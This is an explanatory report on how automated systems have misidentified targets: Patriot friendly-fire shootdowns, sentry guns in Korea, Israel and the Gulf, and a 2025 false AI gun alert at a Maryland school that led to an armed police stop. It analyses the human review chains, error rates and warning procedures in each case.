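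They also differ on the computer's error. In CNA's account, it misidentified the jet as a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false missile track. The Patriot's interceptor had its own seeker, which searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet. Ding explains that Patriot radars placed close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

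Either way, the soldiers had less confirmation than they thought. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, then a second battery detected one too, and operators at all three places became "increasingly confident" that it was real. If interference between neighbouring radars caused the track, it could easily have done so at both batteries, and the second report would not have been independent evidence.

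An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### What investigators found and what the Army changed

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 was unreliable, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it after it had done poorly in so many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a month in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

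The panel also pointed out that Patriots had many opportunities to make a mistake. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft up to 2.5 million times. Two shootdowns in 2.5 million opportunities is less than one error per million. But Patriots fired on only 11 targets, and two were friendly, an error rate of 18 per cent. A test that covered every friendly flight would make the system look almost perfect, but it would not show how often a missile symbol was right, which is what a soldier who saw one needed to know.

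Ding gives a higher figure, 25 per cent of 12 engagements, but this includes an incident in which no Patriot fired. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, according to FlightGlobal (2004). Nobody was hurt. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one, so each had misidentified the other.

The panel mainly recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley doubts that a supervisor can do much. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People struggle to stay alert for that long, and when something happens they need time to work out what the machine is doing. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

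Ding goes further, arguing that even experienced crews could have done little because the IFF flaws left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. He puts more blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software. They did not test whether soldiers could manage it until near the end of development, when its basic design was hard to change. His argument about the crews fits the Tornado well, since the crew had no wider air picture to consult and the aircraft sent no IFF reply. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because information identifying the jet as friendly was available and nobody looked at it. Better training or a clearer display might have saved White.

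Some of the missing safeguards were outside the Patriot's software. CNA points out that planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base, and that nobody made sure the E-3 and the batteries had the same air picture. A corridor in which batteries held fire would have protected a jet even if its transponder had failed and the computer had misclassified it.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Later the Army added more oversight of firing decisions and began to teach operators that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. In 2017 the Air Force still controlled every Patriot shot. Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they were fully proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational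 tests, especially in situations new to operators.

### The case for firing quickly

Defenders of automatic engagement argue that a ballistic missile leaves no time for a longer exchange. Ignoring air resistance, the flight time of a missile on the most efficient path is:

flight time = √(2 × range ÷ *g*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A missile that travels 150 kilometres is in the air for just under three minutes. In that time the radar has to detect it and predict where it will land, and the interceptor has to reach it. Because missiles in Iraq might carry chemical weapons, the coalition also wanted to hit them at high altitude. If all this takes two minutes, the crew have just under one minute left, and several missiles may arrive at once.

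Hawley agrees that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot. Crews can also trust the machine too little and delay when they should let it fire. He warns that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for the Air Force to authorise each shot, so the ban that followed White's death in effect put the Patriots out of action. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the ban might have done.

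The 2003 results support the defenders on ballistic missiles. Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. If a missile that got through would kill 20 people and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a real missile is above one in eleven. Patriots fired at ten targets they had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine were real.

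But the same argument does not justify the shot at the Tornado. Patriots fired on only 11 targets, and the Tornado, a friendly jet, was the only one they engaged as an anti-radiation missile. One case is too few to give a rate, but it is a good reason not to apply the same default action to every kind of missile. A crew that suspects an anti-radiation missile can also stop transmitting, which makes them harder for the missile to find but leaves the troops they are protecting without cover.

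These figures also exclude any false tracks that no battery fired at, so the symbol may have been wrong more often than one time in ten. The crews had only a minute to decide, but that does not excuse a failure to prepare. The Army could have loaded the codes and narrowed the criteria beforehand.

### Aircraft lost since 2024

The US military has lost at least five more fighter jets to friendly fire since December 2024, four of them in the 2026 war with Iran. Everyone on board survived. None of the public findings lists automation as a cause.

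On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The ship had been trying to intercept missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The Navy published its findings a year later. It had found too little joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the naval units, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026).

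On 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged this (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service also list all three as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026).

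It is less certain what fired on the three American F-15Es. The announcement suggested a missile battery on the ground, but the Wall Street Journal, citing three unnamed people, reported that it was a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to the military news site The War Zone. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that the pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, and noted that the US military had not publicly confirmed this. The announcement could still be accurate, since fighters are part of a country's air defences. If the reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the case should not be listed with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

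The latest loss was a US Air Force F-16, which went down off Oman on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it is unclear whether they hit it (Slayton, 2026). Central Command is still investigating, and its statement does not identify the aircraft that fired or explain how the error happened.

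The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Like the old term, the new one does not distinguish between causes such as a broken transponder, a false radar track and a pilot's mistake.

People also make these mistakes without automatic systems. CNA counts 19 American casualties from friendly fire in the major combat of 2003, and White was the only American killed by a Patriot. At least ten of the others were Marines at Nasiriyah, where pilots of A-10 ground-attack aircraft had been told that no friendly troops were north of a bridge, but the Marines had already crossed it.

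## Sentry guns in Korea, Israel and the Gulf states

A sentry gun is a turret that automatically detects and tracks people, and some versions can also shoot them without an operator. It combines most of the escalation sequence in one machine, with a sensor to detect a person, a loudspeaker to challenge him and a gun. A person on foot carries nothing like the aircraft transponder that a Patriot battery can query for a code, so the gun or its operator has to classify him by his appearance and behavior.

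*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found only three models of sentry gun in the world. South Korea's Samsung Techwin completed the SGR-A1 in 2006, Israel's Rafael completed Sentry Tech in 2007, and South Korea's DODAAM completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. All three use ordinary and infrared cameras to find people by their heat and movement, and none can tell a civilian from a soldier.

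### From detection to fire

SIPRI describes most of the steps below. The figure for the SGR-A1's detection range comes from Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012). The description of the Israeli chain of command comes from a Haaretz article that Bresheeth reposted in *June 3, 2010* (2010).

| Step | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II | Sentry Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic, to two miles by day and one at night | Automatic, to 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night | Automatic, with soldiers also watching the screens |
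| Classification | The machine picks out people, and the operator judges who they are | The machine picks out people and can reportedly sense explosives under their clothes | A soldier judges by gait and by what the person is carrying |
| Challenge | The operator speaks through the turret | The turret can question and warn people by itself | The operator can speak through the turret, or open the dome that hides the gun |
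| Expected answer | Raised arms, or a password in some accounts | Unknown | Going away |
| Warning fire | Rubber bullets in some accounts | Unknown | Shots near the person |
| Lethal fire | An operator fires, with a commander present | An operator enters a password and then fires, in the mode that users reportedly chose | A soldier fires after a battalion commander or his deputy approves |

Published descriptions of the SGR-A1 differ on several of these steps. Human Rights Watch puts the range of the SGR-A1's guns at two miles, as does Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border*, which also mentions the rubber bullets. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, gives 800 metres, which is much more plausible for a light machine gun. The two-mile figure is probably the range of the cameras.

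Accounts of the spoken challenge differ even more. An early report, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ*, said that the robot would have no speaker for warning intruders. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes a robot that tries to identify people by voice recognition and an access code. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* describes an acoustic device whose tone makes intruders so nauseous that they drop to the ground. Some of these accounts may describe different versions, since Samsung built the robots to order and sold the weapon as an optional extra, according to the trade site Security Informed. SIPRI's version, in which an operator gives the challenge, is the safest to rely on because it needs the least technology.

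If the access code existed, it could not have distinguished a defector or a lost farmer from an attacker, because none of them would have known it. Identification friend or foe has the same limit.

### Could the SGR-A1 fire on its own?

The main evidence that the robot could decide to shoot on its own dates from 2007, when Myung Ho Yoo, the head of Samsung's development team, spoke to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He said that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot was capable of making it. On its own, this is thin evidence, since an engineer could say the same about a gun with no such ability. The institute's journal, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, reported more directly that the robot "does have an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision".

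Samsung denied that its sentry gun could fire on its own. It told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots could not automatically fire at what they detected. The sales literature quoted by IFSEC Global describes the gun as a "remote controlled system" with a choice of automatic or manual tracking.

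Velez-Green replies that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could have admitted to an automatic mode, because campaigners were already attacking them over "killer robots". He may be right, but then Samsung would have denied the mode whether or not it existed, so the denial is weak evidence either way. He also points out that a California Polytechnic report for the US Navy's research office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations describe an autonomous function. If they all relied on the IEEE article, they add very little to it. The claim still circulates, for example at the think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, which classes the SGR-A1 as a gun that humans only supervise and says it confronts intruders aloud on its own.

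Most likely, Samsung built an automatic mode into at least one version of the SGR-A1, but the guns South Korea tested needed a person to fire them. Human Rights Watch and SIPRI both say the gun in use depended on a human command. SIPRI adds that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander, and that the SGR-A1 had been retired by 2017. No SGR-A1 is known to have fired at a person by itself.

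### Why buyers of the Super aEgis II wanted a human

DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to carry out the whole sequence automatically, including the shooting. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added modes in which a person either authorises each shot or supervises and can veto it, but kept the fully automatic mode. The company said that every user had chosen human authorisation.

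This is the manufacturer's account at second hand, and it does not explain which mistakes the buyers feared. They may have feared shooting their own staff, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the gun to protect air bases and important infrastructure, where many of the people nearby work for them. Suppose a worker strays into the guarded strip once a month and an attacker enters it once in ten years. Over ten years, the gun would detect 120 workers and one attacker, so firing automatically at everyone it detected would be absurd even if its cameras never mistook a dog for a man.

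DODAAM was reportedly working on software to recognise friends and enemies by their uniforms. This would help identify the base's own soldiers, but not cleaners, contractors or an attacker in a stolen uniform. In Korea, it would label a defecting North Korean soldier as an enemy, because his uniform would not show that he was defecting.

Human authorisation is also optional. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, reports that DODAAM can modify most of the safety features at a customer's request to allow automatic fire. It says that there have been a few incidents of people entering a prohibited zone guarded by the exported guns, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in automatic mode.

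There is usually much more time to wait for a human decision here than at a checkpoint. By day, the cameras detect a person at 3 kilometres, and the gun can hit individual targets at 2 kilometres. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 12 minutes to cover the kilometre in between. At night, the gap shrinks to 200 metres, which would take a walker more than two minutes and a runner 40 seconds. Hills and trees would shorten these times, but operators rarely have to decide about a lone walker within six seconds, as soldiers do with an approaching car.

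Velez-Green bases his case for automatic fire on a different threat. South Korea's defences are spread thinly over 250 kilometres, and Seoul is only 35 miles from the border. He argues that waves of attackers at several points could overwhelm operators who had to approve every target, and that a sniper could escape while an operator waited for approval. A gun that fires without approval would therefore make an invasion less likely to succeed, and so less likely to happen. The argument about mass attack is reasonable, but it supports using the automatic setting during an invasion, when hundreds of people are crossing at once, and gives little reason to use it on an ordinary night when the cameras have found one man.

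He also concedes that a supervisor with a veto would probably not save the first innocent person the gun shot at, because the supervisor could not foresee the mistake. The veto would stop the gun from shooting others afterwards, but that would not protect someone crossing alone.

Remote guns can also fail to fire. In early May 2020, four North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post. The South Koreans tried to reply with a remote-controlled machine gun, but a "system problem" stopped it from firing, so they fired about 30 rounds from smaller weapons. StrategyPage identifies the gun as a Super aEgis II and guesses that its sensors may have found nobody to aim at. North Korea later said that inexperienced troops had fired by accident. If so, the South Koreans had misread the North's intent, and the gun's failure to fire had limited their response.

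### Two minutes to authorise fire at the Gaza fence

Sentry Tech is the only one of the three systems with a substantial public record of shooting people. Israeli soldiers called it "Spot and Strike". Each tower on the fence around Gaza had a metal dome that opened to reveal a heavy machine gun, which a soldier aimed with a joystick from an operations room several kilometres away. Shachtman (2009), in *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?*, said the towers created "automated kill zones", but the guns he described were remote-controlled. Harris (2016), reporting from the fence for the US broadcaster NPR, also found that soldiers in an observation room controlled both the camera and the gun.

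In the Haaretz article, Major Uri Avital of the Field Intelligence Corps explained how the soldiers reached a decision to fire.

1. A lookout watched one stretch of land every day and learned to recognise the Palestinians who lived on it or visited it. If someone's walk or load suggested an attacker, she reported him, a step the army called "incriminating".
2. Her shift commander examined the screen and decided whether to pass the report on.
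3. The battalion commander or his deputy decided what to do, often after coming to look at the screen himself. He could have the dome opened as a deterrent, order a shot near the person to scare him away, or order the soldier to hit him.
4. A qualified lookout sat down at the controls. The gun had two safety catches, and an officer in another room operated one of them.

The procedure took less than two minutes. The army enforced a closed strip up to 300 metres deep inside the fence, according to The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*. A walker would take about three and a half minutes to cross the strip at its deepest, so the commander had time to try a warning first. A runner could cross it in about a minute, before the officers had finished the procedure, unless the lookout had reported him earlier.

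This sequence has two strengths. Only lookouts with at least a year's experience in the Gaza area could operate the gun, and they already knew what was normal there, which ISAF's troops in Afghanistan had to learn. Unlike a gunner at a checkpoint, the operator could also watch for another minute at no risk to herself, though the delay might endanger soldiers or villagers near the fence.

The later checks involved several officers but were not fully independent. The shift commander, the operations room and the battalion commander looked at the same picture, usually after an experienced lookout had told them that it showed a terrorist. Avital called the lookout "the professional, the authority". If she mistook a hoe for a rifle, the officers above her had no other information that would reveal the error.

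Opening the dome was a clever warning because it needed no language and hurt nobody. It worked only on people who were looking at the tower and knew what the gun meant. Avital said the Palestinians had learned what to expect, but a farmer bent over his crops would not see the dome open, and the closed strip was unmarked.

The army refused to say how many people it had shot with the system. Haaretz put the number at apparently several dozen in the first two years. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) reported that the guns had killed dozens of "Palestinian terrorists" and that many more people had fled. According to The National, the army admitted killing at least two Palestinians with Sentry Tech in December 2009, several hundred metres inside the fence. None of these accounts establishes how many of the dead were armed, how many had been warned, or how many people turned back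 when a dome opened. Without those numbers, nobody outside the army can work out how often the lookouts were wrong. Colonel Tal Braun, who ran the lookouts' training school, told Haaretz that no graduate had failed to shoot when required.

### Is everyone in the zone an enemy?

Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any person in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas as an enemy, according to Velez-Green. He defends this because the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians live there and most North Korean refugees escape through China, Laos and Thailand. He would not use such a gun on the border between the United States and Mexico, where very few of the people crossing are a military threat.

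His description of the zone is not quite right, because a South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside its southern half. The bigger problem is that his inference from refugees confuses the share of refugees who cross the zone with the share of people in the zone who are refugees. Suppose that 1,000 people flee North Korea in a year, that only 1 per cent of them walk across the DMZ, and that five armed infiltrators cross too. Then 99 per cent of refugees have avoided the zone, but two-thirds of the people the gun detects there are refugees.

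The real proportion seems to be at least that high. StrategyPage reports that most of the people South Korean forces detect and warn in the DMZ are North Koreans trying to escape. The warning usually persuades them to identify themselves or turn back. A gun that treated everyone as an enemy would therefore misidentify most of the people it detected. It would detect animals more often than people, because wildlife has thrived in the zone while people stay out.

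It is also unclear how many of these guns South Korea has put there. Samsung said it had deployed its sentries along the DMZ, and Human Rights Watch reported that South Korea installed some for testing in 2010. But SIPRI wrote in 2017 that none of the South Korean guns had ever been inside the zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. These accounts could all be true if the guns stood on the southern edge. StrategyPage says that the South Korean army later bought most of the Super aEgis II guns for use on the DMZ. A gun on the edge can still shoot someone inside the zone, so the assumption that the zone is empty matters either way.

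The assumption was weaker still in Gaza. People lived and farmed next to the closed strip, and nothing on the ground showed them where it began. A lost farmer was safest if the lookout on duty had seen him there before, but a gun that classified people by heat and movement would not have recognized him.

### Can the person hear, and can the gun see the answer?

The Super aEgis II has a focused loudspeaker that can deliver audible warnings at 3 kilometres, according to StrategyPage. Sound takes almost nine seconds to travel that far, so the simple program imagined in the first section, which waited three seconds between steps, would have advanced two steps before the person being warned heard the first word.

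A person may also hear someone shouting without understanding what they want. Air absorbs high frequencies much more strongly than low ones, and high frequencies carry consonants such as *s*, *t* and *f*. Over 3 kilometres on a mild day, air removes less than 10 decibels from a sound at 500 hertz but around 70 from one at 4,000 hertz. Wind makes speech even harder to understand.

A spoken answer is harder still, because the person has no loudspeaker. In still, open air, spreading alone weakens a sound as follows:

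level at distance *d* = level at 1 metre − 20 × log₁₀(*d*)

A loud shout of 90 decibels at one metre falls to 50 decibels at 100 metres, 32 at 800 metres and 20 at 3 kilometres. Quiet countryside has a background level of about 30 decibels, so a password shouted from 800 metres, the limit of the SGR-A1's range, would be barely louder than the background, and one shouted from 3 kilometres would be quieter than it. Beyond a few hundred metres, the only practical way to answer a challenge is with something the camera can see.

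The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise arms held high in surrender, and Velez-Green adds that it could recognise someone dropping a weapon. Human Rights Watch reproduces a 2007 photograph of a test in which a soldier plays a surrendering enemy. A soldier who knows which gesture the camera is meant to detect is the easiest case. No results are public for real surrenders that the camera missed or other movements that it mistook for surrender, and no error rates are public for any other step in the three systems.

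For a harmless person to get through a fully automatic challenge, all four conditions from the checkpoint cases have to hold. Suppose that 90 per cent of willing people hear the warning, 90 per cent of those understand it, 90 per cent of those are able to make the right gesture, and the camera recognises 95 per cent of the gestures:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.69

About three in ten people who were willing to surrender would fail the sequence, although no single step looks bad. These percentages are invented, but the manufacturers would need to measure all four to know how safe the sequence was, and a good score for gesture recognition would cover only the last.

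A defector has the best chance of getting through, because he speaks Korean, expects guards and wants to surrender. But "go back" and "stop and raise your hands" are very different orders to him, and going back could be dangerous. He can't raise both hands if he is carrying a child or has injured an arm. If the turret uses the acoustic device that IFSEC Global describes, he may fall to the ground, and the camera would have to recognise that a man lying down is surrendering.

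A deaf person would fail at the first step no matter how often the loudspeaker repeated the warning, as deaf men in Iraq did when soldiers shouted at them. A flashing light or a dome that opens gives him a separate chance to notice. A human operator who sees him keep walking without hurrying or hiding may also suspect that he hasn't heard.

### From the fence to the street

Israel later placed remote-controlled guns in populated areas. In 2022 it installed one at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, that could fire stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas (OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022)). The OECD entry, whose summary was written by AI, states that the system tracks and fires at targets autonomously. Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), however, describes the system as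 remote-controlled, which fits the army's practice at Gaza. As with the SGR-A1, automatic tracking seems to have been misreported as automatic firing.

The Hebron gun gives its operator more options between a warning and live fire than the Gaza towers did. But nearly everyone at a town checkpoint has an ordinary reason to be there, and tear gas drifts over people who have done nothing. "We know not to open anything," Hussein al Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, told the Los Angeles Times.

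Remote turrets on American military vehicles can give a more selective warning. The US Army has more than 10,000 of them, and StrategyPage reports that an upgrade added a green laser, so that the operator can dazzle a suspicious person before using the gun. Soldiers shone the same signal at Calipari's car in Baghdad. The operator is safer inside the vehicle than in an open turret and has better night vision, but some soldiers miss being able to hear what is going on around them, and it is harder for them to notice a driver shouting back.

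Israel has also put guns on robotic vehicles. In 2010 The National described the Guardium, an armoured robot car that patrolled the borders with Gaza and Lebanon, could travel at up to 80 kilometres an hour and could shoot at targets. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2022 that a robotic vehicle with cameras and machine guns was patrolling volatile borders. People who live near a fixed tower can learn where it is dangerous to walk, but a patrolling vehicle's field of fire moves with it, so a farmer can come within range while staying in one place.

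## A Maryland school, October 2025: an AI weapon detector and an armed police response

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. An AI camera system had flagged an object in his hand as a possible gun, but the officers found only a Doritos packet on him. Two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The principal had not noticed the cancellation and passed the alert on.

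Unlike the sentry guns in Korea and Israel, this system had no weapon, so people carried out every step after the detection. The reviewers whose job was to catch false alarms caught this one within two minutes.

### From the camera to the police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County's schools introduced it in 2023 and now have a three-year, $2.6 million contract, according to The Baltimore Banner. An alert is supposed to go through four steps. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the first two, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the other two.

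1. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the images.
2. The monitoring staff either discard the alert or forward it to the school system.
3. Trained staff in the school system's safety department validate or cancel it.
4. If they validate it, the department calls the police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more.

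Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". They are not supposed to decide whether to call the police.

At Kenwood, the alert went through five sets of hands.

| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Images that the software had rated 90 per cent likely to show a gun, according to the students' lawsuit | Forwarded the alert at 7.04 pm |
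| The school system's safety director, its safety manager and a police department representative | The alert | Cancelled it by 7.06 |
| The principal | The alert video, on a phone | Reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, at 7.17 |
| The school resource officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| The officers who responded | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Began arriving at 7.23 |

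Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reviewed the incident in November 2025 and found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the packet. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Griffin (2025), in one of the first reports, wrote that Allen had put the packet in his pocket when he finished eating. The camera may have caught him doing so, and putting a small shiny packet away looks much like putting away a pistol. Omnilert said the lighting had made the packet look like a gun. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the image.

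The lawsuit says the police handcuffed and searched all four friends waiting for a lift home after football practice, though early reports described the police handcuffing only Allen. In the students' account, reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards them shouting. The boys put their hands up. After the searches, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". A frightened teenager might well have run, and officers who believed one of the boys was armed could easily have taken that as a sign of guilt.

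### Why the cancellation did not reach the officers

The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators that they had also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds. According to the lawsuit, the principal reported the alert without checking whether it was still active. Both accounts could be true if the principal tried to reach the safety staff but couldn't.

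The principal also had much less practice with alerts than the people who cancelled this one. The county's schools have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If there were 4,000 in two years, the central safety staff handled five or six a day, while each of the county's 165 schools averaged about one a month. Someone who sees a blurred image of a possible gun once a month is more likely to believe it than someone who sees several a day.

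After 7.17 the cancellation was unlikely to catch up with the alert. The students' lawyers say that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*). A screenshot does not change when the alert is cancelled. The precinct then sent officers to look for an armed person, and that description did not mention that the report had started with a camera alert or that anyone had reviewed it. Similarly, the two soldiers who shot Yotam Haim in Shuja'iyya had not heard their commander's order to hold fire.

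Omnilert says in its defence that "everyone who received" the alert "was notified" of its cancellation. But a notification can be sent without being read, and the officers who went to the school were responding to a separate call. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police department, and the department's representative had helped to cancel it. The procedure had no step for passing what these people knew to the precinct, which decided to send armed officers.

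Sending an alert to many people makes it more likely that someone will respond to a real gun. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) gives this redundancy as the reason why several people receive each one. For a cancellation, the effect is the opposite, because one person who misses it can restart the alarm:

chance that everyone notices the cancellation = (chance that one person notices it)ⁿ

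Here *n* is the number of recipients. If each of 15 people independently has a 95 per cent chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that all of them notice it is 46 per cent. With three recipients it is 86 per cent. Most people who miss a cancellation will not call the police, so the danger is smaller than the chance of a missed cancellation, but it grows with each added recipient.

The school system could have let the principal report the cancelled alert and had the dispatcher tell the officers that three reviewers had found no threat in the images. The officers could then have checked from a distance or asked to see the video before they drew their guns. This would be safer than forbidding principals to report alerts that the safety staff had cancelled, because reviewers sometimes miss real guns and a principal may know something they do not.

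### What the military cases can and cannot explain here

A shortage of time explains much about the shootings in Iraq and over the Persian Gulf, but there was plenty of time at Kenwood. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, and another six before the police arrived. By then the image was 19 minutes old. Even if it had shown a gun, it would have been poor evidence of who was holding one at 7.23.

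The police also operated under different rules from soldiers responding to hostile intent. American police may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion of a crime, a much lower standard than the one for deadly force. The alert therefore led first to a stop and a search. One question in the lawsuit is whether the officers had enough suspicion to stop each of the four students.

Nobody fired, so the incident cannot show how likely such an alert is to end in a death. The students could also hear, understand and obey the officers' orders, which many drivers at Iraqi checkpoints could not. The earlier steps are easier to compare with a military system. A false classification, a correct review and a lost message could occur in the same order if the last person in the chain controlled a sentry gun. An autonomous gun that fired on the first classification would have left no time for the review.

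### Why nearly all the alerts are false

Matthews reports the inspector general's figures for the system's use in Baltimore County between November 2023 and November 2025. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts it forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. If both percentages cover the same period and cameras, about 4,000 of every 100,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than 40 required a call.

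The lawsuit treats the second figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99 per cent. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A toy pistol may need no police response, but software that flags one has done roughly what the schools bought it to do. The figure measures how often reviewers thought police were needed, not how often a gun was on camera.

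Still, most of the alerts must have been false, and the reason is the same as for the Iraqi drivers who ignored a warning: real threats were very rare. Suppose that each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted sees 500 harmless objects in people's hands on each of 180 school days. That makes 855 million chances for a mistake in a year. Suppose also that the software wrongly flags only one harmless object in a million, and that ten real guns appear on camera and it catches them all:

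share of flags that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 855) = 1.2%

These inputs are invented, but they show that a detector can classify almost every object correctly and still be wrong in almost 99 per cent of its alarms. For half its alarms to be real, it could raise only one false alarm for about every 85 million objects.

The software reportedly gave Allen's packet a score of 90 per cent. If such scores were reliable, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a gun. Fewer than one in 100 of the alerts that reached the schools needed the police, so either very few had such high scores or the scores were much too high. A reviewer who sees "90 per cent" beside a blurred picture may reasonably think that the software has detected something he can't see.

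Neither of the inspector general's figures shows how many guns the software missed, because the records include only objects it flagged. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a fellow student dead and then killed himself. Omnilert's system was running but gave no alert before the shooting began. The company said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading (SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*). A student he injured sued the company in May 2026. Lowering the alert threshold would help the software detect guns that show up poorly on camera, but it would also cause more false alarms and would not help with guns too far away to show up at all.

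The Maryland Center for School Safety's interim study says only that alerts for non-weapons are "not uncommon" and that a person must verify every alert. It does not include a controlled test, in which people would carry guns and harmless objects past the cameras under different lighting and at different distances to measure both missed guns and false alarms. The center planned to gather formal evaluations of the technology for a final report due by 1 December 2026.

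Other detectors have made similar mistakes. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a system called Wi-AI because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system, so some errors were to be expected.

### Was the system biased?

Allen is Black, as are the three friends who were with him. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Banner that he believed racial bias played a part and doubted the principal would have alerted the police if the boys had been white. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes objects and does not use race or gender.

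That finding does not show that the software is equally accurate for students of all races. Software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish from a dark hand in poor light. Testing for this would require comparing how often the software wrongly flags students of different races who are holding the same things. No examination of the software could answer Davis's separate question about the principal.

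### What changed after the incident

The school system first said that Omnilert had worked as intended. On 28 October 2025 it issued a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, Julian Jones, promising reminders about the procedure in annual safety training. Administrators concerned about an alert were to contact the safety director or another senior official directly. The police department would remind its school officers what to do after hours. Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance* reports that the police also said the officers had responded proportionally to the information they had. That may be fair to the officers, but the department had helped cancel the alert and could have given them better information.

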